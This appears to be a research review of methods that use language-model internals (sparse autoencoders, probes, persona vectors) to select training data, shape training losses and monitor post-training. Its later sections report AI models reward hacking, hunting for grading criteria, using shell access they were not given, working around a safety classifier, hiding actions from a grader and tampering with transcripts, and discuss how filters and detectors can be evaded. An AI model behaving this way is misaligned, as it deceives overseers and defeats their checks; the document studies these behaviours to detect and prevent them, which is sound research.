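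Goodfire, where Bhalla and colleagues did this work, sells access to a tool based on it. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) argues that using a language model to read a dataset means guessing what another model will learn, while activations allow a direct measurement, but it does not test the two approaches head to head. The LMArena result suggests that part of the benefit comes from using an SAE to propose the concepts, regardless of which network's activations it takes as input.

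### From finding a problem to fixing it

Bhalla and colleagues compared filtering with other ways of using the same information, including reward shaping. Reward shaping adjusts the comparison between answers inside the DPO loss for a feature's score, so a pair has less effect on training if the feature already explains why one answer was preferred. If the scores come from a frozen model, this works much like reweighting the pairs, although formally it changes the loss.

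On models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the most consistent way to restore refusals of harmful requests without adding needless refusals. Filtering can only stop the data from teaching a behaviour, whereas a heavier shaping term can teach the opposite behaviour.

DPO on Dolci also made the model use more bold type, emojis, tables and other decoration. All the methods had trouble targeting one kind of formatting precisely. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one kind, the others usually declined too. Filters built on linear probes seemed to respond to decoration in general. SAE features were more selective, but they reduced the formatting less.

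Narrow behaviours were even harder to reduce. After DPO, the model flattered users who asked nonsensical physics questions and invented links when people asked for help with sensitive topics. It also wrote more of an odd kind of fan fiction that it had previously tended to refuse. The researchers tried to reduce four such behaviours, but only the invented links became less common by a statistically significant amount.

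Bhalla and colleagues discovered the fan fiction problem with an SAE, then used an ordinary text search to remove examples that matched telltale patterns. DPO still made the behaviour more common, and they later found a larger cluster of similar examples in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage. Whether this counts as selecting data with internals depends on whether a forecaster is considering the discovery or the filtering.

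### Choosing and ordering maths problems

Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, used SAE features to organise about 103,000 maths problems for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their method, SAERL, makes three decisions before training:

- **Which problems to use.** A small model attempts each problem, and the method projects the resulting gradients onto SAE feature directions. It keeps problems with strong gradients, skips those too similar to one it has already kept, and adds back the problems that the small model never solved.
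- **When to use them.** The method sorts problems into ten clusters by their active features. It estimates difficulty mainly from the same features, after learning from 3,000 labelled problems, and orders each cluster from easy to hard.
- **Which to put together.** Each batch of 128 comes mostly from one cluster, with a few problems exchanged with another. Exchanging eight worked best of the five settings tested.

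SAERL trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 43% of the problems and reached an average score of 52.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 49.5% for ordinary training on all the problems. It reached a fixed target accuracy in 310 steps instead of 537. Selection alone gave 52.4% and ordering with batching alone gave 52.5%, so combining them mainly saved time. On the 7B version, the average rose from 60.0% to 61.9%.

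Ordering the problems by the dataset's own difficulty labels gave 50.6%. Jing and colleagues also repeated both halves of their method with raw activations in place of SAE features, which gave 50.8% for selection and 50.3% for ordering and batching. Raw activations therefore did about as well as the difficulty labels, and most of the gain depended on splitting the activations into SAE features.

SAERL improves mathematical ability, so a question about how developers align models would normally exclude it, but one only about whether internals informed post-training would include it. The same problem will arise with other work on data selection, such as *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses SAE features to choose examples for instruction tuning.

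### Whose representations the filter reads

These methods all use some network's representations of the training data, but often not those of the model that the developer trains.

| Method | Network it reads | Relation to the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, persona vectors | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Same model, before fine-tuning |
| Goodfire, probe | OLMo 2 7B | Same model, before DPO |
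| Bhalla and colleagues, SAE | Llama-3.1-8B | Same model, before DPO |
| Jing and colleagues, training the 1.5B model | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for selection, Qwen3-1.7B for ordering and batching | Same model for selection, another model for the rest |
| Jing and colleagues, training the 7B model | The same two small models | Other models throughout |
| Movva and colleagues, SAE | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | Unrelated embedding model |

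An earlier copy of a model is a reasonable stand-in for the one being trained, at least for character traits. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), persona vectors extracted early in pretraining still steer the fully post-trained model.

The SAE that Movva and colleagues trained, however, reads the output of an embedding model that nobody is trying to align, so its features describe the answers, not how the model being trained processes them. Counting this as using internals would cause the same problem as counting ordinary reward models. Every neural text classifier computes activations, so ordinary data cleaning with one could resolve the question.

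A rule limited to the model under training and its earlier copies would exclude the embedding model. It would count SAERL's selection step when the developer trains the 1.5B model, but not when the developer trains the 7B model on the same selected problems. Resolution criteria need to specify whether a smaller relative of the trained model is close enough to count. They should also cover a developer who downloads a dataset that someone else cleaned with internals, and who may not know it was cleaned that way.

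### Repeated rounds with the same tool

Filtering a fixed dataset once does not train the model to evade the filter. This protection weakens if developers use the relabelled pairs to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, as happened with Cundy and Gleave's lie detector.

Pressure can also build up over several runs. Suppose a developer filters the data with a probe, trains a model, tests it with the same probe, and repeats the process with a stricter filter if the probe still finds a problem. The model that eventually passes may be sound, or it may have faults the probe can't detect.

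How much this matters is so far a question of argument, not measurement. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that discarding models that fail a test is much safer than training a model to pass it. Let $g$ be the share of training runs that produce a sound model, and let $a$ and $b$ be the chances that a sound and an unsound model pass. Then

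$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{g\,a}{g\,a + (1-g)\,b}$$

Training on the test raises $b$ towards $a$, and once the two are equal, passing is no evidence that a model is aligned. Discarding models that fail does not change $a$ or $b$, but the post concedes that this may not help much. If only 1% of runs produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

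The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so retrying does no harm by itself if each run is an independent draw. A long series of failures is still a bad sign, because it suggests that $g$ is small. But a developer who cleans the data between runs isn't making independent draws, because each round removes the examples that the tool can recognise. The remaining examples that teach the unwanted behaviour are increasingly ones the tool can't recognise, so $b$ rises even though nobody trained on the score. If each round's model also writes the candidate examples for the next, the process becomes a slow form of reinforcement learning in which the reward is for getting text through the filter.

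The closest experimental evidence is the screening experiment by Wong and colleagues, in which some models kept hacking in ways the probe missed. None of the data-selection studies ran repeated rounds, so the size of the effect over several filtered datasets is unknown.

A developer can reduce the risk by testing the finished model with something other than the filter. Goodfire's probe study had a language model score the responses, and Bhalla and colleagues counted formatting with a plain text search. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the earlier post, argues that some measures of alignment are more useful in training and others are better held out of it. The quality of the tool also matters. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that iterating against detectors of misalignment is useful, and more so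 when the detectors are more robust.

### The four facts for data selection

The persona-vector method, Goodfire's probe and the SAE used on Dolci all use the internals of the model as it was before the relevant training stage. SAERL uses the internals of one or two small models, which may not include the one being trained, and the SAE used on LMArena uses those of an unrelated embedding model. In every case the information affects training through the data, except when Bhalla and colleagues use it for reward shaping or steering.

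Training on a fixed, filtered dataset does not create pressure to evade the reading of model internals. Any such pressure comes from outside that training run and acts on the text rather than directly on the activations.

The deployed model contains no probe, vector or SAE, and inspecting it would not reveal that anyone had filtered its training data. In the DPO experiments, preference optimisation is the only training method, and model internals are used only to select the preference data.

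## Training objectives that include sparse-autoencoder features

SAE features can be used in the training objective as well as to help choose the data. For example, in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops widely used models, released 14 sets of SAEs for seven models from its Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. The team tested the SAEs at several stages of post-training. Each SAE reads one layer and represents each token by its 50 or 100 most active features.

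### Keeping a model in one language

Multilingual models sometimes slip into the wrong language, for example by putting a Chinese word into an English answer. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning gives the model correct answers to imitate but never presents the slip as a mistake. To address this, *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss term that limits the features of the unwanted language. The Qwen team later included this method in its toolkit.

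They first checked that these features contribute to the slips. The Chinese feature's value rose steadily over the tokens before a switch to Chinese. Subtracting that feature's direction just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting the English feature's direction had little effect.

To train against slips into Chinese, the method works as follows:

1. For every SAE feature, it takes the average activation on Chinese text and subtracts the average on other languages. The top-ranked features form the set $S$.
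2. It measures the usual value $m_{s,j}$ of each of these features $s$ on text in every other language $j$. The value is $z_s(h) = W^{\mathrm{enc}}_s\cdot h + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_s$, taken before the ReLU, so it can be negative.
3. During fine-tuning on text in language $j$, it penalises any value above the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_s(h) - m_{s,j}\big)\Big]$$

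If a Chinese-language feature usually has a value of −2 on English text, a token where it reaches 1 adds 3 to the penalty, and a token where it falls to −4 adds nothing. A threshold of zero would ignore a rise from −2 to −0.5, and in most tests it worked less well than a threshold set at the feature's usual value.

Deng and colleagues tested five models of up to 9 billion parameters, with three unwanted languages and two dataset sizes. In 23 of the 30 combinations, the method cut slips into the unwanted language by more than half compared with ordinary fine-tuning. In Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the larger datasets, slips into Chinese fell from 0.81% of responses to 0.22%, and slips into Korean fell from 0.36% to zero. In Qwen3-8B, slips into Chinese fell by only 31% and 26%.

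Two other methods used only the model's output. One lowered the predicted probability of tokens from the unwanted language, and the SAE method did better in all 30 combinations. The other was reinforcement learning with a reward for staying in the right language, and the SAE method did better in 28 of the 30. The reinforcement learning used only 10,000 examples, so more training might have narrowed the gap. General ability changed little in most models, though Qwen3-8B lost 2.1 points on a multilingual version of MMLU and 2.9 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations.

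The penalty sends gradients through the SAE's encoder into the model, as in the setup that ruined Fel and colleagues' probes. This does less harm here because language switches can be detected without the feature. Deng and colleagues counted them by checking which writing system the characters belonged to. Deception has no such simple check, so success against language switching is weak evidence that the same loss would be safe to use against deception.

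A similar loss term barely reduced toxicity in Wehner and Fritz's experiment, probably in part because they fine-tuned on toxic comments. Deng and colleagues applied their penalty to text that was already in the right language, so learning the text didn't conflict with lowering the penalty.

### Steering a model into its own mistakes

Models occasionally repeat the same passage endlessly. Reinforcement learning does little about this because the training samples seldom contain an example to penalise. The Qwen team used sparse-autoencoder features to produce more examples.

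To find the features, the team compared each repeated token's activations at its first and last occurrence in responses that had got stuck repeating themselves. Some features rose sharply between the two. Amplifying them made normal responses repeat, and suppressing them reduced repetition in responses prone to it. The same features were active when a model repeated a question on request or copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. A penalty like the one for language could therefore have damaged useful behaviour.

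The method instead samples a group of responses to each prompt and steers just one of them towards repetition, by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. The ordinary reward then scores the whole group. The training algorithm is a version of DAPO, which, like GRPO, compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

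Training makes a response more likely if its $\hat A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If eight ordinary responses all earn a reward of 1, every $\hat A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing. If the eighth is instead a steered response that gets stuck repeating itself and earns 0, its $\hat A_i$ is −2.6 and each of the other seven gets +0.4, so the model learns to avoid repetition.

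The Qwen team tested this method on three Qwen3 models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. On about 10,000 held-out prompts, it reduced endless repetition much faster and further than ordinary reinforcement learning, which had only a modest effect. Effects on other abilities were mixed. The largest model's score on a multilingual maths test rose from 76.6% to 82.4%, compared with 77.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B became slightly worse at following instructions.

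The team first tried steering the model towards better answers. That failed because adding a feature can't supply the several correct steps a hard problem needs, and it can make the text less fluent. Neither drawback matters for an example the model is supposed to avoid.

This method depends on model internals, but its reward scores only the text. It also differs from preventative steering because it uses the vector only to help write a bad example, which training then penalises.

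### Filling gaps in safety data

The Qwen team also used SAE features to write new safety examples for Qwen3-8B. A language model read descriptions of the features and picked out those relevant to safety. The team then looked for the ones that no example in a sample of existing safety data had activated. For each of these, a language model wrote a matching request, some disguised versions of it, and a response, which was a refusal if the request was harmful and a helpful answer otherwise. The team kept a request only if it activated the intended feature in Qwen3-8B.

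The finished examples covered 99.74% of the target features. High coverage is expected because the method generates examples for particular features and discards those that miss their target. A model's behavior after fine-tuning on the examples is a more useful test. The table compares four sets of safety data, each added to the same 50,000 general examples.

| Safety examples | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
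|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 new without target features | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 new with target features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With target features, 8,000 examples did almost as well on safety accuracy as 120,000 existing ones, so Alibaba Cloud advertises a roughly 15-fold gain in data efficiency. Safety accuracy gives equal weight to resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. The features helped the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the whole improvement over the other sets of 8,000 came from fewer needless refusals, and slightly more attacks succeeded.

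### Demonstrations, not reported production use

None of this establishes that Alibaba used SAE features to train a released model. The language experiments started from base models, which have had no post-training, and the repetition experiments started from models the team had fine-tuned for the purpose. The safety experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on public datasets. *Qwen-Scope* presents all three as uses that the toolkit makes possible, and leaves how to make interpretable directions part of training pipelines to future work. Alibaba Cloud likewise wrote in its announcement that the toolkit "holds potential for model optimization". Neither document names a released Qwen model that the company trained in this way.

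The choice of models supports the same conclusion. Six of the seven models the SAEs cover are base versions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead trains SAEs on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models because these are closer to what people use.

Alibaba could have used the methods since then. Qwen was already publishing Qwen4 models by December 2026, and the *Qwen-Scope* report covers earlier generations, so it can't show how Alibaba trained them. A question about whether a major developer has published such methods would resolve yes. For a question about whether a developer has used them in a released model to resolve yes, there would have to be a statement that the developer used them to train a particular released model. A report that they were tested on Qwen3-8B would not be enough.

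### A preference loss with a feature constraint

The Qwen methods add internals to supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2024), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, added them to preference optimisation. Their method, Feature-level constrained Preference Optimization (FPO), changes the DPO loss in two ways:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\bar\rho_w - \bar\rho_l) - \delta\big)\big]$$

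The first change is that $\bar\rho_w$ and $\bar\rho_l$ are the familiar log-ratios divided by the length of each answer. The second is the constraint $\delta$, which depends on how far the SAE features for an answer $y$ have moved since training began:

$$D(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in I_k}\big(\bar f_i^{\,\theta}(y) - \bar f_i^{\,\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)^2, \qquad \delta = \eta\beta\big[D(y_l) - \mathrm{sg}\,D(y_w)\big]$$

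Here $\bar f_i^{\,\theta}$ is a feature's average activation in the model under training, $\bar f_i^{\,\mathrm{ref}}$ is its average in the starting model, $I_k$ contains the most active features, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the constraint. The symbol sg means that no gradient passes through the term after it, so the constraint's only gradient comes from the rejected answer. This gradient discourages changes to how the model represents that answer.

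An earlier method, TDPO, had a similar aim but compared the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. This comparison takes a lot of memory because Gemma 2, the model family in these experiments, has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. FPO compares a small number of features, and the developer can compute the starting model's values once and store them. This reduced memory use by about 17% compared with TDPO.

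FPO's gains in quality were small. In length-adjusted comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, Gemma-2-2B trained with FPO beat the DPO version 51.7% of the time and the version without preference training 54.7% of the time. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 51.0% and 51.2%. FPO was about even with the better variant of TDPO.

In this standard form, FPO selects features by how active they are, regardless of what they mean, so the SAE serves as a compact summary of the activations. Yin and colleagues also tested choosing features by topic. Constraining features for French reduced French output from 80% to 3%, while German and Italian changed less. Constraining features for harmful content reduced the attack success rate from 30% to 5%, but constraining safety features raised it to 80%, so the effect depends on which features are chosen.

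### An adapter that learns which features to adjust

In Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), by Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, preference training leaves the language model's weights alone. It trains a small added network, called an adapter, that reads the activations at one layer and decides which SAE features to turn up or down for each token:

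$$u = W_a h + b_a, \qquad v_i = \mathrm{sign}(u_i)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|u_i| - \tau_i\big), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \sum_i v_i W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

A positive $v_i$ strengthens feature $i$ and a negative one weakens it. If $u_i$ is within the threshold $\tau_i$ of zero, the adapter does not change the feature. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the adapter adjusted 95 features per token on average.

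Despite the method's name, the training samples no responses. It uses fixed preference pairs and the loss from SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, plus a charge on the size of the adjustments:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x) - m\right)\right] + \kappa\,\|v\|_1$$

The constant $m$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should lead.

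The adapter was good at lowering this preference loss. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the loss fell from 6.99 to 2.58, compared with 2.19 when SimPO trained all the weights. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it fell from 6.09 to 2.46, lower than the 2.74 reached by training all the weights. But the resulting assistant was much worse. The larger model's score on a school maths test fell from 76% to zero, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Ferrao and colleagues present the adapter as a way to study preference training, not as a competitor to it.

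Each of the adapter's adjustments applies to a feature with a description, so the researchers could examine what the adapter had learned. They sorted the features into a style group, which covered topics such as formatting and punctuation, and an alignment group, which covered topics such as honesty, ethics and safety. Then they switched off the adapter's adjustments to one group at a time and measured how much the preference loss rose.

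| Model | Loss with all adjustments | Without alignment features | Without style features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 |

The average style feature mattered about 37 times as much as the average alignment feature in the smaller model and nearly six times as much in the larger one. The adapter also reduced alignment features' share of the active features. Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that could not adjust style features. With these adapters, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, rose from 56.1% to 60.1% in the smaller model and by less than a point in the larger one. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 recovered only to 5.6%.

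This suggests that the preference data rewarded presentation more than honesty, which fits Bhalla and colleagues' finding that DPO increased bold type and emojis. The result is weaker evidence about what normal preference training teaches, because normal training produced far more usable models from the same kind of data, at least at the larger size. Also, a language model did the sorting, and its labels agreed only moderately with people's.

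### Steering from preference data without training

Dynamic SAE Steering for Preference Alignment (*DSPA*; Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses preference pairs without gradient-based training of the model. It needs two SAEs, one on an early or middle layer to describe the prompt and one on a later layer to change the answer.

Before deployment, the method runs all $N$ preference pairs through the model and builds a table of associations:

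$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g(x_k)\,\big[\tilde\rho(x_k, y_k^{w}) - \tilde\rho(x_k, y_k^{l})\big]^{\top}$$

The vector $g(x_k)$ marks the features unusually common in prompt $k$. The vector $\tilde\rho$ gives the share of an answer's tokens on which each later-layer feature is active. A negative entry in $A$ means that, for prompts with a given feature, a given later-layer feature was active more often in rejected answers than in preferred ones.

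For each new prompt, the method finds the prompt's 32 most common features and uses the table to pick the 16 later-layer features most associated with rejected answers. As the model writes, the method lowers any of these 16 that are active on the current token by a fifth of the strongest feature's activation, but never below zero. If the strongest feature is at 20, one of the 16 features at 6 drops to 2, and one at 3 drops to 0.

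Wedgwood and colleagues compared this with DPO on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations out of 10, and on AlpacaEval. All versions started from the same fine-tuned models.

| Model | MT-Bench: start / DPO / DSPA | AlpacaEval: start / DPO / DSPA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.91 / 4.36 / 4.39 | 17.5 / 15.8 / 19.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.39 / 5.05 / 5.02 | 21.1 / 17.4 / 20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.12 / 5.52 / 4.86 | 13.5 / 24.6 / 17.8 |

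DSPA roughly matched DPO on MT-Bench with the Gemma models but was clearly behind on Qwen3-8B. Wedgwood and colleagues tuned DPO only lightly, so DPO might do better with more tuning. DSPA's advantage is that it needs less data and compute. With 250 preference pairs instead of about 61,000, it scored 4.82 on MT-Bench with Gemma-2-9B, while DPO scored 4.10. On Qwen3-8B with the full dataset, building DSPA's table took about one-fifteenth as long as DPO and used one GPU instead of four.

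The 50 features that DSPA is most inclined to weaken also mostly concerned style. Of these, 34 concerned the flow of conversation, such as filler phrases and polite openings, compared with 15 of 50 random features. Few concerned formatting, which had been prominent in FSRL. Only one of DSPA's 50 was directly about safety, and it responded to talk of illegal or harmful activities. Here too, a language model wrote and sorted the feature descriptions, and people did not systematically check them.

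### Where the target comes from and what the method acts on

FPO, FSRL and DSPA all learn from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by AI, as do the DPO models that Yin and colleagues and Wedgwood and colleagues used for comparison. All of these methods therefore aim to produce answers more like the preferred ones, but they act on different things. DPO changes the model's weights based on output probabilities, and FPO does the same while limiting how much the features change. FSRL trains an adapter to adjust the features, and DSPA adjusts them with a table.

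"Preference-based" describes where the target comes from, while "internals-based", for these methods, describes what the method acts on. A method can be either or both. Ferrao and colleagues point out that their adapter could learn from any differentiable objective. If a developer trained it to imitate example answers, it would still act on internals but would no longer use preferences. The language-switching method already acts on internals without using preferences, since its targets are example answers and a developer's choice of which language to avoid.

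"Internals-based" is also commonly used for methods in which internals help supply the target. RLFR takes its reward from probes, and Liu and colleagues used SAE features to judge preference pairs in SparseRM. A clear forecasting question would separate what supplies the target from what the method changes. An option labelled "internals instead of preferences" excludes FSRL, which depends on both.

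Even the line between changing activations and changing weights is less firm than it looks. If an adapter adds $\Delta(h)$ to the activations before a layer with weights $W$, the layer computes

$$W\big(h + \Delta(h)\big) = Wh + W\Delta(h)$$

A change to $W$ that depends on the input could produce the same extra term, $W\Delta(h)$. Ferrao and colleagues use this equivalence to relate their adapter to LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique that adds small trainable matrices to a model's weights. A criterion that requires "a change to the model's weights" should therefore specify whether added components count.

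### The four facts for SAE-based objectives

In the table, "starting model" means the model before the training stage in question.

| Method | Whose activations | Where they enter | Do weight updates push on the reading? | What remains in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning against language switching | Model under training | Loss | Yes, downwards, with gradients | New weights |
| Reinforcement learning against repetition | Model under training | Forward pass, while writing one response per group | No, the reward scores only text | New weights |
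| Safety-data synthesis | Starting model | Data | No | New weights |
| FPO | Model under training and starting model | Loss | Yes, towards the starting model's values on rejected answers | New weights |
| FSRL | Language model with frozen weights | Forward pass, in training and use | Only the adapter learns, and it sets the features directly | Original weights, adapter and SAE |
| DSPA | Starting model | Forward pass, in use only | No weight updates | Original weights, two SAEs and the table |

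## Developers who read internals during training and let people decide what to change

SAE features can influence training even when they appear in none of its formulas. A developer can read them while training is under way and give the results to people, who may then repair a faulty task, change the reward or remove bad data. If training runs in stages, with data and tasks $D_k$ and reward $r_k$ at stage $k$, the arrangement is

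$$\theta_{k+1} = \mathrm{Train}(\theta_k;\,D_k,\,r_k), \qquad (D_{k+1},\,r_{k+1}) = \mathrm{Decide}\big(D_k,\,r_k,\,\text{readings of } h\big)$$

The first step is ordinary training. Only the second step uses the activations $h$, and people carry it out, so no gradient passes through a detector and no response gets a lower reward because a detector flagged it.

### Monitoring the training of Claude Mythos Preview

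Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview in this way during post-training. The company gave this model only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work, and describes the monitoring in the system card it published in April 2026. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in environments, each of which supplies a task, some tools and a way of scoring the result. A transcript is the record of one attempt. The monitoring worked as follows:

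1. Anthropic trained an SAE on a snapshot of the model from post-training, at a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. An automated pipeline built sets of contrasting examples and used them to find features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress. Researchers added other features that they had noticed while investigating individual transcripts.
3. At intervals, Anthropic sampled transcripts and recorded the highest activation of these features in each. It flagged a transcript if this value reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
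4. A pipeline based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. It dropped those in which a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, for instance because the model was reading about deception or writing a dishonest character in a story.
5. People read the most concerning groups.

Because the threshold is relative, the number of flags doesn't measure how common misbehaviour is. If the calibration set resembles the training transcripts, a single feature will flag about 10,000 of every million transcripts, however well the model behaves. Most of the work is therefore sorting the flagged transcripts.

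In one flagged episode, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored. It eventually found the grading criteria. In another episode, the model was supposed to work in a web browser but found a way to run shell commands instead, and a feature for bypassing security was active.

A third episode involved a bug in the environment. The task required deleting some files, but the model had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them. This was a valid solution, and someone checking only the result would have had no reason to reject it. But a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered the plan. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for ignoring a restriction, while it represented this as wrong, might teach it to ignore instructions elsewhere. Someone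 who reads such a transcript can remove the conflict by supplying the missing tool.

Anthropic writes that it sometimes mitigated training issues that the monitoring revealed, but "never used feature activations as a direct training signal". It does not say how many issues it fixed or what difference the fixes made. To measure that, it would have to repeat the training without the fixes, which would be expensive for a model of this size.

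### Why the readings need interpretation

Automatically penalising such a feature could have backfired. Anthropic's researchers steered an earlier version of Mythos Preview with features for transgressive actions, such as destroying data without permission. Strengthening these features made the behaviour more likely in some contexts but made the model more cautious in others, apparently because it made the transgression more salient. A penalty might therefore weaken the model's recognition that an action is a transgression, and that recognition sometimes stops it from acting.

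The researchers also used an activation verbalizer. Anthropic made it by training a copy of an earlier version of the model to describe the content of the activation at a single token in ordinary language. These descriptions can include invented details, so Anthropic gives weight only to concepts that appear in them repeatedly.

The two tools can give different readings of the same action. In one coding session, a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model then left a place for the user to add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active while it wrote this workaround, although the text mentioned none of them, but the verbalizer described the model as treating the request as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the model represented its action as getting round a check, but not as wrong. An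 automatic score based only on the features would have missed this distinction.

Anthropic developed the same idea further in its natural language autoencoders, which train Claude to translate its activations into readable text. In a May 2026 paper, its researchers describe tracing an odd behaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to malformed training data. A developer who finds such a fault can repair the data and train as usual. A forecaster who looked only at the training algorithm would not see that internals had played any part.

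Developers cannot always trace a behaviour to its source. Anthropic had some success linking aggressive behaviour in Mythos Preview to post-training data that specifically rewarded it, but found it hard to attribute changes to more general mechanisms inside the model. Many of the unwanted behaviours were present in the base model before post-training, so fixing the reinforcement learning environments could not have removed their original cause.

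### Probes for reward hacking

In September 2026 Goodfire proposed a similar use for probes. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, engaged in reward hacking in between 50% and 96% of attempts on three common benchmarks for agents. An attempt counted as reward hacking if the model recognised an evaluation, reasoned about hidden tests, or copied a solution from memory when told to solve the problem itself. These criteria are broader than those in Wong and colleagues' experiments, where the hack was to overwrite the function that ran the tests, so the rates aren't comparable. Goodfire's rates also come from benchmarks and may not match the rates during training.

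Goodfire found the relevant direction by taking a difference in means on simple synthetic examples of code. To check what it represented, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in use, and another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither text resembles the code used to find the direction, which suggests that the direction represents something general about gaming a measure. These examples don't show how often a probe would raise a false alarm.

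According to Goodfire, the probes caught cases missed by language models that read the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. Such misses are plausible because a model can leave the hack out of its written reasoning or interfere with the record. Goodfire cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Some of the models involved tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

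In a small number of Mythos Preview's training episodes, Anthropic also found signs that the model was considering how a grader would score its work, though its written reasoning did not mention this. In one episode, it was considering how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions.

When a probe flags a case that a text monitor does not, the case could be a hidden hack or a false alarm. Telling them apart requires further evidence, such as a published solution that matches the model's answer. Gathering that evidence takes time, which is scarce. Goodfire notes that Anthropic's investigation of recent cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts. If a probe flagged 1% of them, there would be about 4.8 million to examine.

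### When checking the output is enough

A small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B illustrates when a probe adds nothing. The model had to work out sums from left to right, and an automated checker supplied the reward. The researcher planted a bug that made the checker also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus.

At first the model never found the exploit, so training could not reinforce it. The researcher then put the wrong number in the prompt as a hint, added an example in which someone copied it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model copied the hint every time, and its true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

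A linear probe separated hacked from honest answers with an AUC of 0.998. But comparing the answer with the hint identified every hack, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. The probe did little better than chance before the model started writing, when a warning would have been most useful.

To try to produce a hack that would be harder to see, the researcher next accepted answers only if they included several lines of working. The model learned to do the sums, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. It could have written plausible steps that ended in the wrong number, but it never did this often enough for training to reinforce it.

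This experiment used one very small model on an artificial task, with one run of each version, so it is weak evidence about larger models. It does show that a probe is worth having only when a simple check of the output can't recognise a hack, since otherwise the developer can put that check into the reward. Copying a solution from memory, which Goodfire found in large models, is different because the copied program may be entirely correct, so running it on more test cases would not reveal where it came from.

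### Repairing the environment

Goodfire proposes to use its probes to find broken environments and impossible tasks, and to repair them before training continues. The earlier arithmetic for the deception penalty shows why this can work without any penalty. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests with probability $q$ and a hack passes with probability $u$. If a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, honesty earns more on average when

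$$q > u$$

In the earlier example, $q$ was 0.4 and a hack always passed, so the developer needed a penalty weight above 0.75. If a repair reduces the hack's chance of passing to 0.1, an honest attempt earns 0.4 and a hack earns 0.1, even without a penalty. Hiding the hack from the probe also doesn't increase the reward, because the probe's score isn't part of it.

If a task is impossible, $q$ is zero, so any hack that passes even occasionally earns more than an honest attempt. The developer therefore has to make the task solvable or remove it. Wong and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B hacked more often on a harder set of problems, which fits this account.

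Fixing faulty environments also makes more sense than discarding hacked attempts when hacking is very common. At the highest rate Goodfire measured, discarding every hacked attempt would leave only 4% of attempts to learn from. A single faulty environment may cause thousands of hacks, and a person needs to fix it only once.

The method still depends on detection, because a repair closes only the loophole that someone found, and a model may learn to exploit another that the probe doesn't detect. Using the same probe to decide when the repairs are finished carries the same risk as repeated rounds of data filtering.

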